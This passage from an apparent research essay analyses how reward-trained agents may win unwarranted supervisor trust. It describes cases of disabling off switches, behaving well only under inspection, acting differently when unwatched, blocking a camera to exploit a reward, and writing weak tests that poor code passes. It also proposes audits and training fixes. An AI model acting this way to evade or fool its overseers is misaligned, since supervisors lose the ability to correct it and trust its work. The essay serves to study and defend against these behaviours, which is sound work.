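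Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing the system with one that does nothing. This is a poor baseline for measuring influence on trust in the system itself, because a robot that does nothing gives its supervisor no evidence about how well it works, so even an honest robot would count as influencing her. A more useful baseline is a robot that chooses its actions without considering trust, like the one Chen and colleagues used for comparison.

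### How learning algorithms respond to overrides

Whether an agent acts on these incentives depends partly on its learning algorithm. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. So a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes in is the more important job.

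"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. The paper proves that Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has this property. A related algorithm called Sarsa doesn't, although a small change makes it safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this to other ways of changing an agent's actions. An ordinary Markov decision process has situations, actions, a reward, a discount factor and a rule for what happens next. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one more rule:

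P_A(*a* | π, *s*)

This is the probability that action *a* actually happens in situation *s* when the agent follows policy π. If a supervisor always stops the robot from lifting the glass, the probability of lifting it is 0, even if the policy selects that action. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it proceed.

An agent can avoid such changes to its actions in two ways:

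- An *adversarial state incentive* favours moving to situations where the changes constrain it less, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch.
- An *adversarial policy incentive* favours policies that avoid triggering a change at the current step, for example by looking harmless on inspection.

Clearing bottles to build trust fits the adversarial state incentive if trust is part of the situation. Reaching for the glass in a way that hides where the arm is going fits the adversarial policy incentive.

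Both incentives exist under *reward maximisation*, which means searching for the policy with the highest total reward. The total reflects any reward the agent loses when someone overrides it, so any way of avoiding overrides can raise it. Evolution strategies maximise reward in this sense, by trying out whole policies and favouring those that score best.

Q-learning instead aims for *Bellman optimality*. It estimates a value for every situation and action that satisfies

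Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ × expected value of the highest Q(*s*′, *a*′) in the next situation *s*′

The rule P_A doesn't appear in this equation, for two reasons:

1. Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of *a* when it is actually carried out. If the supervisor substitutes another action, the algorithm updates the value of her action instead.
2. The last term assumes that the agent will be free to take its best action at the next step.

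Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, and it has neither adversarial incentive. Standard Sarsa uses the value of the next action actually carried out, so it accounts for future overrides but not the current one. It therefore has only the adversarial state incentive. A variant, Virtual Sarsa, uses the value of the action the policy would have chosen and has neither incentive.

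These results require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if a supervisor always blocks some of them. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the agent ignore some interruptions at first and obey them more reliably over time.

### What happened in the experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in an environment where the agent first chooses between a simulation and reality. It gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

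| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, she forces it to abort. Each algorithm had 100 training runs of 10 million steps each, and all its runs produced the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

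| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Standard Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by behaving well in the simulation, which kept the supervisor from stopping the exploit in reality. This resembles winning unwarranted trust, although this supervisor follows a fixed rule and her trust doesn't change. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

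Two further tests used modified environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, the agent could disable an off switch before a supervisor could stop it. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves were random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Standard Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Ignoring changes to its actions is helpful when a supervisor makes them, because the agent doesn't resist, but it is harmful when they come from damage the agent could have avoided.

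The paper reports 15 runs for these two tests in one place and 10 in another. Some Virtual Sarsa runs kept switching between strategies in the off-switch test.

### Why a takeover penalty brings the incentive back

Q-learning probably doesn't solve the trust problem for an agent trained with a takeover penalty, even though it ignores overrides. This is an inference from Langlois and Everitt's equations, not a result they report, and none of their experiments included such a penalty.

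1. Their result assumes that the reward depends only on the situation and the action carried out. A takeover can replace an action, but it can't change how much reward an action earns.
2. A takeover penalty makes the reward depend on the supervisor. If she stops action *a* in situation *s* with probability *c*(*s*, *a*, *T*) at trust *T*, and each takeover costs the agent *K*, its expected reward for choosing *a* is −*K* × *c*(*s*, *a*, *T*).
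3. The situation and the action no longer determine this reward. For the equation to apply again, the situation has to include *T*.
4. The agent's earlier actions affect *T* through the successes and failures that the supervisor sees. Trust is now a feature of the next situation that the agent can change, like the position of its arm.
5. Higher trust makes later penalties less likely, which raises the value of the next situation. Q-learning therefore assigns higher values to actions that build trust.

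In the earlier worked example, doing ten easy tasks first lowers the chance of a takeover on the risky task from 0.50 to 0.25. If *K* is 1 and there is no discounting, Q-learning passes this difference back through the easy tasks to the first choice, where starting with an easy task has a value of −0.25 and starting with the risky task has a value of −0.50. The calculation doesn't use the agent's failure rate, so the clumsy robot learns the same order as the capable one.

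This can happen even if the agent doesn't measure trust. If, once the bottles are gone, people stop the robot less often when it reaches for the glass, the agent only needs to observe which objects are left on the table.

The argument holds only if the penalty counts against the agent's own action. If it counted against the action the supervisor substituted, Q-learning would give the agent no reason to influence her trust. But the agent would learn to avoid her corrections instead of its own mistakes, which would defeat the purpose of the penalty. RLIF penalizes the agent's step before the takeover, and HACO penalizes the action the agent was about to take. A useful penalty has to link the agent's action to the supervisor's reaction, and this link gives the agent something to gain from her trust.

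The protection can also disappear without a penalty. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the training data record the agent's chosen action rather than the one carried out, Q-learning treats the override as a normal consequence of that choice and learns to account for it.

| Reward and recorded action | Can Q-learning gain from influencing trust? |
|---|---|
| Task reward, action carried out | No |
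| Task reward, action the agent chose | Yes, if takeovers reduce the task reward |
| Takeover penalty on the agent's action | Yes |
| Takeover penalty on the supervisor's substitute | No, but the agent learns to avoid her corrections |

Each "yes" assumes that the agent can affect trust and that trust affects takeovers. An agent that considers only its immediate reward wouldn't build trust for later, but it could still learn to reassure the supervisor in a way that prevents a takeover at the same step.

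A guarantee from Everitt and colleagues has a similar gap. They describe agents that judge the future by their current reward function and plan as though it will never change. Such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided the function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A supervisor's trust isn't private, because she may pick up the glass herself when her trust is low.

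It is unclear whether many language models have this protection to begin with. Developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to increase reward. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, behaves differently from the other algorithms they analysed, but leave a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

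## Testing whether fewer takeovers mean better behaviour

A trainer can't tell from theory whether a particular agent has learned to manage its supervisor's trust, so the trainer has to test the agent. The takeover rate can't serve as the test, though people have used it to judge machines.

### California's disengagement reports

In 2014 California began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and "disengagements" every year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition, which covered cases in which the technology failed or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that, on average, 86% of disengagements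 in the 2022 and 2023 reports were takeovers initiated by drivers, sometimes only out of caution. Only 4% of the reports gave distinct descriptions of what had happened.

Companies are easy to rank by miles per disengagement, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned against this. Its last annual announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

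A company can improve the number by choosing easier roads. Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the self-driving car company Cruise, complained that the metric encouraged this, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. The set of reported miles can also change. Reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, according to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA). This is probably because the robotaxi company Waymo moved more of its driving into commercial service, where companies didn't have to report mileage.

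Takeovers can also become rarer because the supervisor becomes less willing to step in. In HackerNoon's *Why Miles per Disengagement Misses the Point*, Starsky Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, describes displaying miles per disengagement on a status board. Managers made it clear that investors cared about the figure, and it improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer went out with the truck and found that the truck still had problems. The safety driver had stopped taking over unless the truck threatened other traffic, believing that this helped the company. An agent that managed the driver's trust would have raised the figure in the same way, though none did so here.

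In April 2026 California adopted rules that end the takeover reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers, where the system had not failed. For an agent trained on takeovers, failures that don't lead to a takeover are a more serious problem. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020) argues that such failures are the main danger in road testing, and proposes counting near misses and broken traffic rules even when nobody gets hurt.

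The new rules close part of this gap. During testing, companies must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Hard braking means the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Companies can detect this from the car's data whether or not the driver reacts. But a car that never detects a pedestrian won't brake for one, and companies report a system failure during testing only if the driver took over in response.

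### An audit in five steps

A trainer with access to the agent can do better than a regulator reading annual totals:

1. Score a random sample of episodes for danger by a method that doesn't use takeovers.
2. Calculate the share of dangerous episodes that the supervisor took over, and the share of takeovers that were justified.
3. Show recordings of the same behaviour to fresh supervisors, who have no history with the agent.
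4. Randomise the supervisor's attention, and separately the cues to it, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.
5. Compare the agent's stated confidence with its success.

### Scoring danger without takeovers

For a car, the score could use how much room it leaves cyclists, or the time until it would hit another vehicle if neither changed speed or direction. For a coding agent, the score could use tests the agent has never seen.

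When an episode ends in a takeover, the supervisor may have prevented the danger, so the auditor has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The auditor can replay the situation in a simulator without the takeover, or cut the recording just before the takeover and ask reviewers what would have happened next. Reviewers who know that someone took over will be inclined to see danger, so the auditor should mix in recordings of episodes without takeovers, cut at similar moments.

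The audit should use equally hard tasks before and after training, or it will repeat the problem of the easy roads. It should also count finished tasks, because an agent that avoids its task, like the lander that learned never to land, would cause very little danger.

### Comparing danger with takeovers

Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 episodes from before training and 1,000 from after. A takeover counts as justified if the episode would have been dangerous without it.

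| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 100 | 40 |
| Dangerous episodes | 120 | 118 |
| Dangerous episodes the supervisor took over | 80 | 35 |
| Unprevented dangerous episodes | 40 | 83 |
| Share of dangerous episodes taken over | 67% | 30% |
| Share of takeovers that were justified | 80% | 87.5% |

Takeovers fell by 60%, from 100 to 40, while dangerous episodes fell by less than 2%. If the supervisor had reacted to dangerous and sound episodes at the same rates as before, she would have taken over 99 times after training. Better behaviour therefore accounts for about one of the 60 fewer takeovers. It could explain the whole drop only if dangerous episodes had fallen to about 27.

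A supervisor who steps in less often may be limiting herself to the most obvious cases. A trainer who reviewed only the takeovers would miss this and see the last row as progress.

Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) did a review of this kind in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*. Their research car drove itself for 236 km on a suburban route, and safety drivers or remote operators took over 30 times. An expert examined the car's logs and judged six of the takeovers unnecessary. Five of the six happened as the car approached objects it had already detected. Seegert and colleagues attribute them to a lack of trust.

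Their scheme for sorting takeovers would be useful in any audit:

| Category | What would have happened without the takeover |
|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | Probably an accident |
| Precautionary | The car was misbehaving but would probably have recovered |
| Regulatory violation | A broken traffic rule, with no immediate danger |
| Operational deadlock | The car would have stayed safely stuck |
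| False positive | Nothing, because the car was driving safely and legally |

An auditor should decide in advance which categories of takeover count as justified. A supervisor has good reason to take over when a car is stuck behind parked vehicles, but doing so isn't evidence that the supervisor notices danger.

The study can't show how many dangerous moments passed without a takeover, because the expert reviewed only takeovers. The same problem affects the success rate for traffic lights. The car passed 312 of 316 lights without a takeover, which Seegert and colleagues report as 98.7% success. If the car had run a red light and the driver had not taken over, that light would have counted as a success.

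The supervisor's practice could explain part of the change in the worked example. A supervisor who has learned which odd-looking moves are harmless will stop fewer sound episodes, and unjustified takeovers did fall from 20 to 5. Practice wouldn't explain why she now misses more dangerous episodes. It can also hide a loss of vigilance, because if she gets better at recognising danger while watching less, the share of dangerous episodes she stops may barely change.

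Reviewers can miss the same dangers as the supervisor, particularly if they see the same camera view or read the same reassuring summary. Suppose they recognise every dangerous episode that she stopped but only half of those she missed. They would count 100 dangerous episodes before training and about 77 after it, so danger would seem to have fallen by almost a quarter. Agreement between two such reviewers is weak evidence that their count is right. A better check is to plant some known failures among the recordings and see how many the reviewers find.

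### How many episodes to score

With 1,000 episodes from each period, the rise in unprevented danger is clear, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 6 percentage points. The rise in the share of justified takeovers could easily be due to chance, since only 40 takeovers remain. With 200 episodes from each period, even the doubling of unprevented danger would be uncertain.

Detecting a rise in rarer dangers takes much larger samples. The table gives the number of episodes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the same proportional rise at the usual 5% significance level.

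| Unprevented dangerous episodes, before and after | Episodes to score from each period |
|---|---|
| 4% and 8.3% | 490 |
| 0.4% and 0.83% | 5,200 |
| 0.04% and 0.083% | 52,000 |

Finding no danger is also weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 episodes contain no danger, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a study which calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries.

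Near misses are more common than accidents, so an auditor who scores them needs fewer episodes. The auditor can also sample more heavily from hard situations and then weight the results to match ordinary work. Neither method reveals dangers that nobody thought to look for.

### Fresh supervisors

Scoring shows that the supervisor now misses more danger but not why. The agent's record may have won her trust, or the dangerous behaviour may have come to look safer. To tell these apart, an auditor can show fresh supervisors recordings from both periods and ask when they would take over. In the simplest case, the results would look like this:

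| Why the original supervisor misses more | Danger stopped by fresh supervisors, old recordings | Danger stopped by fresh supervisors, new recordings |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's record won her trust | 67% | 67% |
| The behaviour itself looks safer | 67% | 30% |

The comparison should be between the two sets of recordings, not between fresh supervisors and the original one. People in a test may watch more closely than someone halfway through a shift, and their mistakes cause no damage. About 25 independent judgements of dangerous episodes per set would usually reveal a gap as large as the one in the second row, but detecting a fall from 67% to 57% would take about 370 per set. Ten judgements from one person aren't fully independent, so they count for less than ten from different people.

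A fresh supervisor who watches many good clips in a row acquires the history that the test was supposed to remove, so the auditor should shuffle the clips and show each supervisor only a few.

Newcomers may also miss a danger because they don't know the job, so it helps to recruit people who have supervised similar work by a different agent. Even then, recordings can't show how the agent would have responded to the new supervisor, so finding that out requires a live test.

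### Randomised attention

The agent can respond to the supervisor's attention only through cues, so the auditor should vary the attention and the cues independently. For example, the supervisor could have a second task in half of the sessions. In a randomly chosen half of the sessions with the task, and half of those without it, the gaze signal sent to the agent would indicate that she is looking away, whether or not she is.

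If the agent takes more risks when the signal shows that the supervisor is looking away, it is responding to the signal. If its behaviour instead changes with her real attention, it has found a cue that the auditor didn't control, such as how quickly she answers its questions. The score should cover only what the agent does before any takeover, because an attentive supervisor cuts episodes short, leaving less time for anything dangerous to happen.

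Where mistakes could hurt someone, the test belongs in a simulator, or a second supervisor whom the agent can't detect has to watch throughout.

Suppose the agent causes danger in 5% of episodes when the signal indicates that the supervisor is watching and 19% when it indicates that she isn't. About 80 episodes per condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would take about 9,600 episodes per condition.

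The auditor should also break the results down by supervisor, since averages can hide bad behaviour aimed at only a few of them. Williams and colleagues' model gave harmful advice to only 2% of its users, and averages hid this. Each subgroup needs enough episodes to be assessed separately.

An agent that recognises the test can pass it by behaving well. A gaze signal could reveal the test if it changes at random or shows an empty room while the supervisor is typing, because neither looks like ordinary work. An auditor can make the test harder to recognise by running it only occasionally during normal shifts. The auditor can also study natural changes in attention, such as those near the end of a shift, but the tasks may differ then too. Even if behaviour doesn't change in any of these comparisons, the agent may be responding to a cue that nobody varied.

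### Stated confidence

The final step is to check whether the agent's stated confidence still distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. The figures below are hypothetical and add up to the same number of dangerous episodes as before.

| | Before: episodes | Before: dangerous | After: episodes | After: dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent says it is sure | 700 | 35 (5%) | 950 | 110 (12%) |
| Agent says it is unsure | 300 | 85 (28%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |

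The agent expressed doubt in 85 of the 120 dangerous episodes before training and in 8 of 118 afterwards. The 50 "unsure" episodes that remain are too few to tell whether the word still carries any information, so the auditor should score more of them.

Success here has to mean success by the independent score, not the absence of a takeover.

Seegert and colleagues recommend showing safety drivers how confident the car is, so that they make fewer unnecessary takeovers. Developers should run this check before adding any such display. The check doesn't cover agents that express confidence without words, for instance by moving smoothly. For those agents, the fresh supervisors' judgements are a better guide.

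### Teaching supervisors where to take over

If an audit shows that supervisors miss too much, teaching them about the agent's weak points may help. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) tested this in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, using summaries of an agent's policy that each consisted of five recorded episodes.

To choose the episodes, Menkes and colleagues scored each possible summary by how well a classifier trained on it alone could predict the agent's actions elsewhere:

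score = average of log P(agent's action | situation)

The average includes situations that the summary leaves out. There were too many combinations of episodes to try them all, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly recombined the better ones.

The agent drove a simulated car on a four-lane highway. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy built around a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. The 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary, then answered ten questions. For each question, they looked at two paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Only the five questions with a correct answer counted. People who had seen a high-scoring summary did better on these (p = 0.02).

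This is evidence that the choice of summary affects whether people know *where* to take over, but we can learn much less from it about calibrated trust. Participants had to pick one scene from every pair, so someone who would almost never take over could score as well as someone who would take over constantly. In the audit's terms, the study tested whether people could tell a dangerous episode from a sound one, but not what share of dangerous episodes they would stop. It also had no group without a summary, so a low-scoring summary might have been worse than none.

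In an earlier pilot, participants who saw collisions in a summary tended to associate the agent with other scenes that contained collisions, even when its speed and lane changes matched different scenes better. A few dramatic clips could therefore lead a supervisor to focus on the wrong things.

The car's policy was fixed, and its flaw appeared only in the left lane. An agent still in training could lose that flaw and develop another elsewhere. A supervisor who relied on the old summary would keep watching the left lane and could miss the new flaw.

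## Changing the training so that trust has to be earned

To change what an agent gains from its supervisors' trust, a trainer has to alter the reward or the data it is based on. Teaching supervisors about the agent's weak points doesn't change that gain.

### Penalizing failures that review finds later

The most direct change is to review finished work and penalize the agent for failures the supervisor let through. The penalty needed depends on how many failures the review finds.

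In the running example, where the agent fails a risky task 40% of the time, extra trust stopped paying once the penalty *F* for an unprevented failure exceeded *K* / *f*. Here *K* is the penalty for a takeover and *f* the agent's failure rate. If review finds only a share *d* of these failures, the agent expects to lose only *d* × *F* for each one. Building trust without improving therefore stops paying once

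*F* / *K* > 1 / (*d* × *f*)

| Share of failures that review finds | Penalty needed if the agent fails 40% of the time | Penalty needed if it fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5*K* | 10*K* |
| 50% | 5*K* | 20*K* |
| 20% | 12.5*K* | 50*K* |
| 5% | 50*K* | 200*K* |

If the supervisor can partly tell failing attempts from sound ones, as in the earlier variant, the 2.5*K* in the table becomes 1.9*K*.

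A trainer rarely needs the penalties in the last column, because a supervisor may be right not to take over from an agent that fails one time in ten. If a failure is five times as bad for people as a takeover, a well-informed supervisor would not take over from an agent that fails less than 20% of the time. Setting *F* to 5*K* / *d* makes the agent's incentive reverse at the same failure rate.

That requires a good estimate of *d*. If the trainer assumes review finds 20% of failures, *F* is 25*K*. If review actually finds 60%, the agent expects to lose 15*K* per unprevented failure, so it gains from being stopped whenever it fails more than about 7% of the time. It might then lower the supervisor's trust on purpose, as Chen and colleagues' simulated robot did by failing with bottles.

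If the trainer overestimates *d*, the agent will again benefit from unwarranted trust. No penalty can deter a kind of failure that review never finds, and training will favour those failures. Wen and colleagues' programming model illustrates this risk, because its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

Review can also remove the gain from misbehaving while the supervisor is distracted, if the reviewer samples unwatched periods as often as watched ones. The main drawback is the labour it requires. If a trainer uses an audit's scores as reward, they are no longer an independent test, so some checks should stay out of training.

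### Relabelling takeovers by whether they were needed

A trainer can also drop the penalty for takeovers that prevented nothing. The table shows the agent's expected loss on the risky task under three rules.

| What costs the agent *K* | At the start | After ten easy tasks | After halving its failure rate instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every takeover | 0.50*K* | 0.25*K* | 0.50*K* |
| Only takeovers that were needed | 0.20*K* | 0.10*K* | 0.10*K* |
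| Needed takeovers and unprevented failures | 0.40*K* | 0.40*K* | 0.20*K* |

With relabelling alone, better work raises the agent's reward as much as extra trust does, but extra trust still raises it. Adding a penalty for unprevented failures removes the gain from extra trust. The agent then loses *K* for every attempt that would have failed, whether or not the supervisor stops it, so its expected loss is *K* × *f* at any level of trust or attention. If review finds only a share *d* of the unprevented failures, the penalty for each one it finds has to be *K* / *d*. That is less than the penalty needed without relabelling, and the trainer doesn't have to know the agent's failure rate to set it.

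Under this combination, needless takeovers no longer lower the agent's reward, so it has no reason to spare its supervisor unnecessary work. A small penalty for such takeovers would help, but the agent would then once again gain slightly from being trusted.

The harder problem is judging what would have happened without the takeover. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of software agents that use tools, shows that such judgements can be unstable. The researchers copied the environment at a decision point, forced each permitted intervention in turn and scored what followed. Over three repeated labelling runs, the best choice changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Picking the best of several interventions is harder than judging whether one was needed, so the labels for takeovers may be more stable.

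Moderate random errors by reviewers do limited damage. If reviewers mark one needless takeover in five as needed, the ten easy tasks are worth 0.03*K* under the combined rule, while halving the failure rate is worth 0.18*K*. Errors that depend on the agent's reputation would be worse, because a reviewer who trusts the agent may excuse the same failures that the supervisor does.

The trainer must also decide, as an auditor would, whether a takeover from a robot that is safely stuck counts as needed.

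### Correcting for the supervisor's trust

A trainer could estimate the supervisor's trust instead of reviewing the work, and adjust how much each takeover, or lack of one, counts. The wary supervisor in the first example stopped 72 of every 100 flawed actions, and the trusting one stopped 20. Suppose that 40% of the agent's actions are flawed and that neither supervisor ever stops a sound one. When the wary supervisor lets an action pass, the chance that it was flawed falls from 40% to 16%. When the trusting supervisor does, it falls only to 35%, so the agent should get very little credit when she doesn't take over.

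The penalty for a takeover needs the opposite adjustment. *When To Seek Help* (2024) also estimates that supervisors stopped the grocery-shelf robot on 6% of hard objects at high trust and 57% at low trust. For the agent's expected loss to be the same at both levels, the penalty for a takeover would have to be 9.5 times as large at high trust as at low trust. That multiplier is hard to estimate. If a trainer had seen 6 takeovers in 100 attempts at high trust, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 12%, and the right multiplier could be from about 5 to 20.

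Measuring trust itself is burdensome. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), participants filled in a 14-question scale before each session. During the task, they reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report. Few people would accept that on a working shift, and frequent questions about trust could change how closely they watch the agent.

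Estimating trust from takeovers avoids the questions but is circular. In the earlier example, halving the failure rate lowered the takeover rate from 0.45 to 0.35, and a modest rise in trust could have done the same. The trainer can't tell from takeovers alone which of the two happened. The estimate also has to include attention, as the model in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* does.

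An agent trained this way no longer gains from trust that the trainer measures correctly, but it still gains from trust that the measurement misses. For example, a supervisor may give the same questionnaire answers as before but have stopped looking at the screen.

### Rewarding trust, or calibrated trust

Some researchers have put trust into the reward directly. Guo and colleagues' fading bonus for trust gains, which kept their simulated scout from giving bad advice, had no guarantee on how much task performance it would sacrifice. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, supply one by adding a *potential-based* reward:

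trust reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

The potential Φ is a score for each situation, here based on the person's trust, and γ is the discount factor. Over *N* rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted total is

γ^*N* × Φ(final situation) − Φ(first situation)

The agent therefore can't collect extra reward by repeatedly losing and regaining trust. Only its starting and final trust matter.

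An earlier theorem guarantees that adding such a reward leaves the best policy for the task unchanged when the interaction never ends, but the best policy can change when the number of rounds is fixed. Guo and colleagues prove that the loss in task reward is at most ε if the new policy's expected final potential exceeds the old policy's by no more than γ^(−*N*) × ε. The designer sets ε to the amount of task reward they are willing to give up.

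They tested this in a simulated search with no human participants, using a reverse-psychology partner like the one in their earlier study. The robot estimated a 6% chance of danger at the first building, so the honest advice was to leave the protective gear off. Without the trust reward, the robot gave the opposite advice whenever trust was below about one half. With ε at 30, it gave honest advice at more levels of trust. With ε at 300, about six times the extra penalty for meeting a threat without the gear, it gave honest advice at most levels. The loss in task reward stayed within ε each time.

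This method doesn't remove the incentive to win unwarranted trust. If a takeover penalty already makes winning unwarranted trust part of the best policy, adding a potential-based reward doesn't change that policy when the interaction is endless. When the interaction is finite, it also rewards the agent for ending with high trust. Guo and colleagues designed the method for the opposite problem, a robot that benefits from distrust.

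They also describe a version for calibrated trust, though they didn't simulate it. The agent gains reward when trust moves towards a target *t** and loses reward when it moves away. The target would have to come from checked results and change as the agent improves.

Rewarding the agent for moving trust toward a target can backfire. In the Beta model with the same starting values and weights as before and a target of 0.6, three easy successes bring trust to 0.62, and a fourth raises it to 0.64. A deliberate failure would then lower it to 0.56, which is slightly closer to the target, so the agent would earn reward for failing.

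Penalizing the size of the gap between trust and the agent's true success rate works better. Suppose the agent loses *c* times that gap on each risky task, as well as *K* for each takeover. In the running example, each extra percentage point of trust lowers the takeover rate by one percentage point, so pushing trust above the success rate stops benefiting the agent once *c* exceeds *K*. The deliberate failure wouldn't benefit it either unless *c* were about 15 times *K*, because the lower trust would bring more takeovers. But this penalty requires measuring both trust and reliability, so it has the problems of both measurements.

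### Stopping credit from reaching earlier steps

A trainer can also give each action credit only for its immediate reward, so that trust built now earns the agent nothing later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this short horizon with an overseer's forecast. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent learns to maximize

immediate reward + approval

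where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered very little. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write simple tests and then poor code that passed them. Training with MONA used the same rewards but didn't pass credit from the code back to the tests. The resulting model had a lower measured reward but did better on independent tests.

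A second experiment is closer to the trust problem, because an early action disables the check on later ones. An agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. The agent trained with MONA didn't learn to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

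Training an agent on takeovers with a short horizon would stop it from making a detour just to show its supervisor an easy success, but might not change the order in which a robot clears a table. If the only reward is a takeover penalty, even an agent that looks one step ahead will start with the bottles, because the supervisor is less likely to take over while it moves them, and her trust will still rise as a result.

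The method also does not prevent single-step tricks, such as a well-timed reassuring message or a shortcut taken while nobody is looking. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think its current action will turn out well.

Approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. When the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the hacking came back. A trainer can still penalize failures found in later review by treating a whole task as one step. A failure then counts against the task that caused it, but the agent gets no credit for gaining trust that helps it on later tasks. Farquhar and colleagues similarly advise using the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately.

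Agents trained this way lose foresight. Chen and colleagues' comparison robot, which ignored trust and reached for the glass first, provoked takeovers that a robot planning ahead could have avoided honestly. Farquhar and colleagues also expected performance to suffer, and in early 2025 they recommended better monitoring over MONA for the systems of the time.

### Letting a learned model decide when to take over

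If a model decides when the agent needs help, the agent gains less from a person's trust. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes one such method, AIM. An expert watches the first two runs and corrects the agent. AIM then trains a score that is low for the expert's actions and high for agent actions that differ too much from them. The agent asks for help when its next action scores above a threshold, set so that about 5% of its recent actions would exceed it. The expert hands back control once the agent's actions are close enough to the expert's own.

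| Success rate after training | Driving | Grid navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| AIM | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| HG-DAgger, where the expert watches throughout | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Thrifty-DAgger, which asks for help when uncertain | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, which for HG-DAgger included steps on which the expert only watched. On the driving task, AIM therefore collected about 1,900 corrected steps and HG-DAgger only 900, so part of AIM's advantage comes from learning from more corrections. The experts were trained neural networks, which don't become less attentive over time, and Cai and colleagues report no tests with people.

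Two related systems were tested on real robot arms. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate progress. When progress stalls for several steps, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a promising situation from an earlier run. They added this to HIL-SERL, which combines reinforcement learning with human corrections. Average success on five tasks rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. With 100 test episodes per method, the difference in success could be due to chance. In the later *UniIntervene++* experiments, which used a partly different set of tasks, the two methods tied at 83.67%.

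UniIntervene++ succeeded 89.67% of the time, with people in control for only 0.77% of training steps. But the robot had some form of assistance for 56.04% of steps, mostly from automated helpers. The human takeover rate is therefore a very poor measure of how well the robot's own policy was doing during training.

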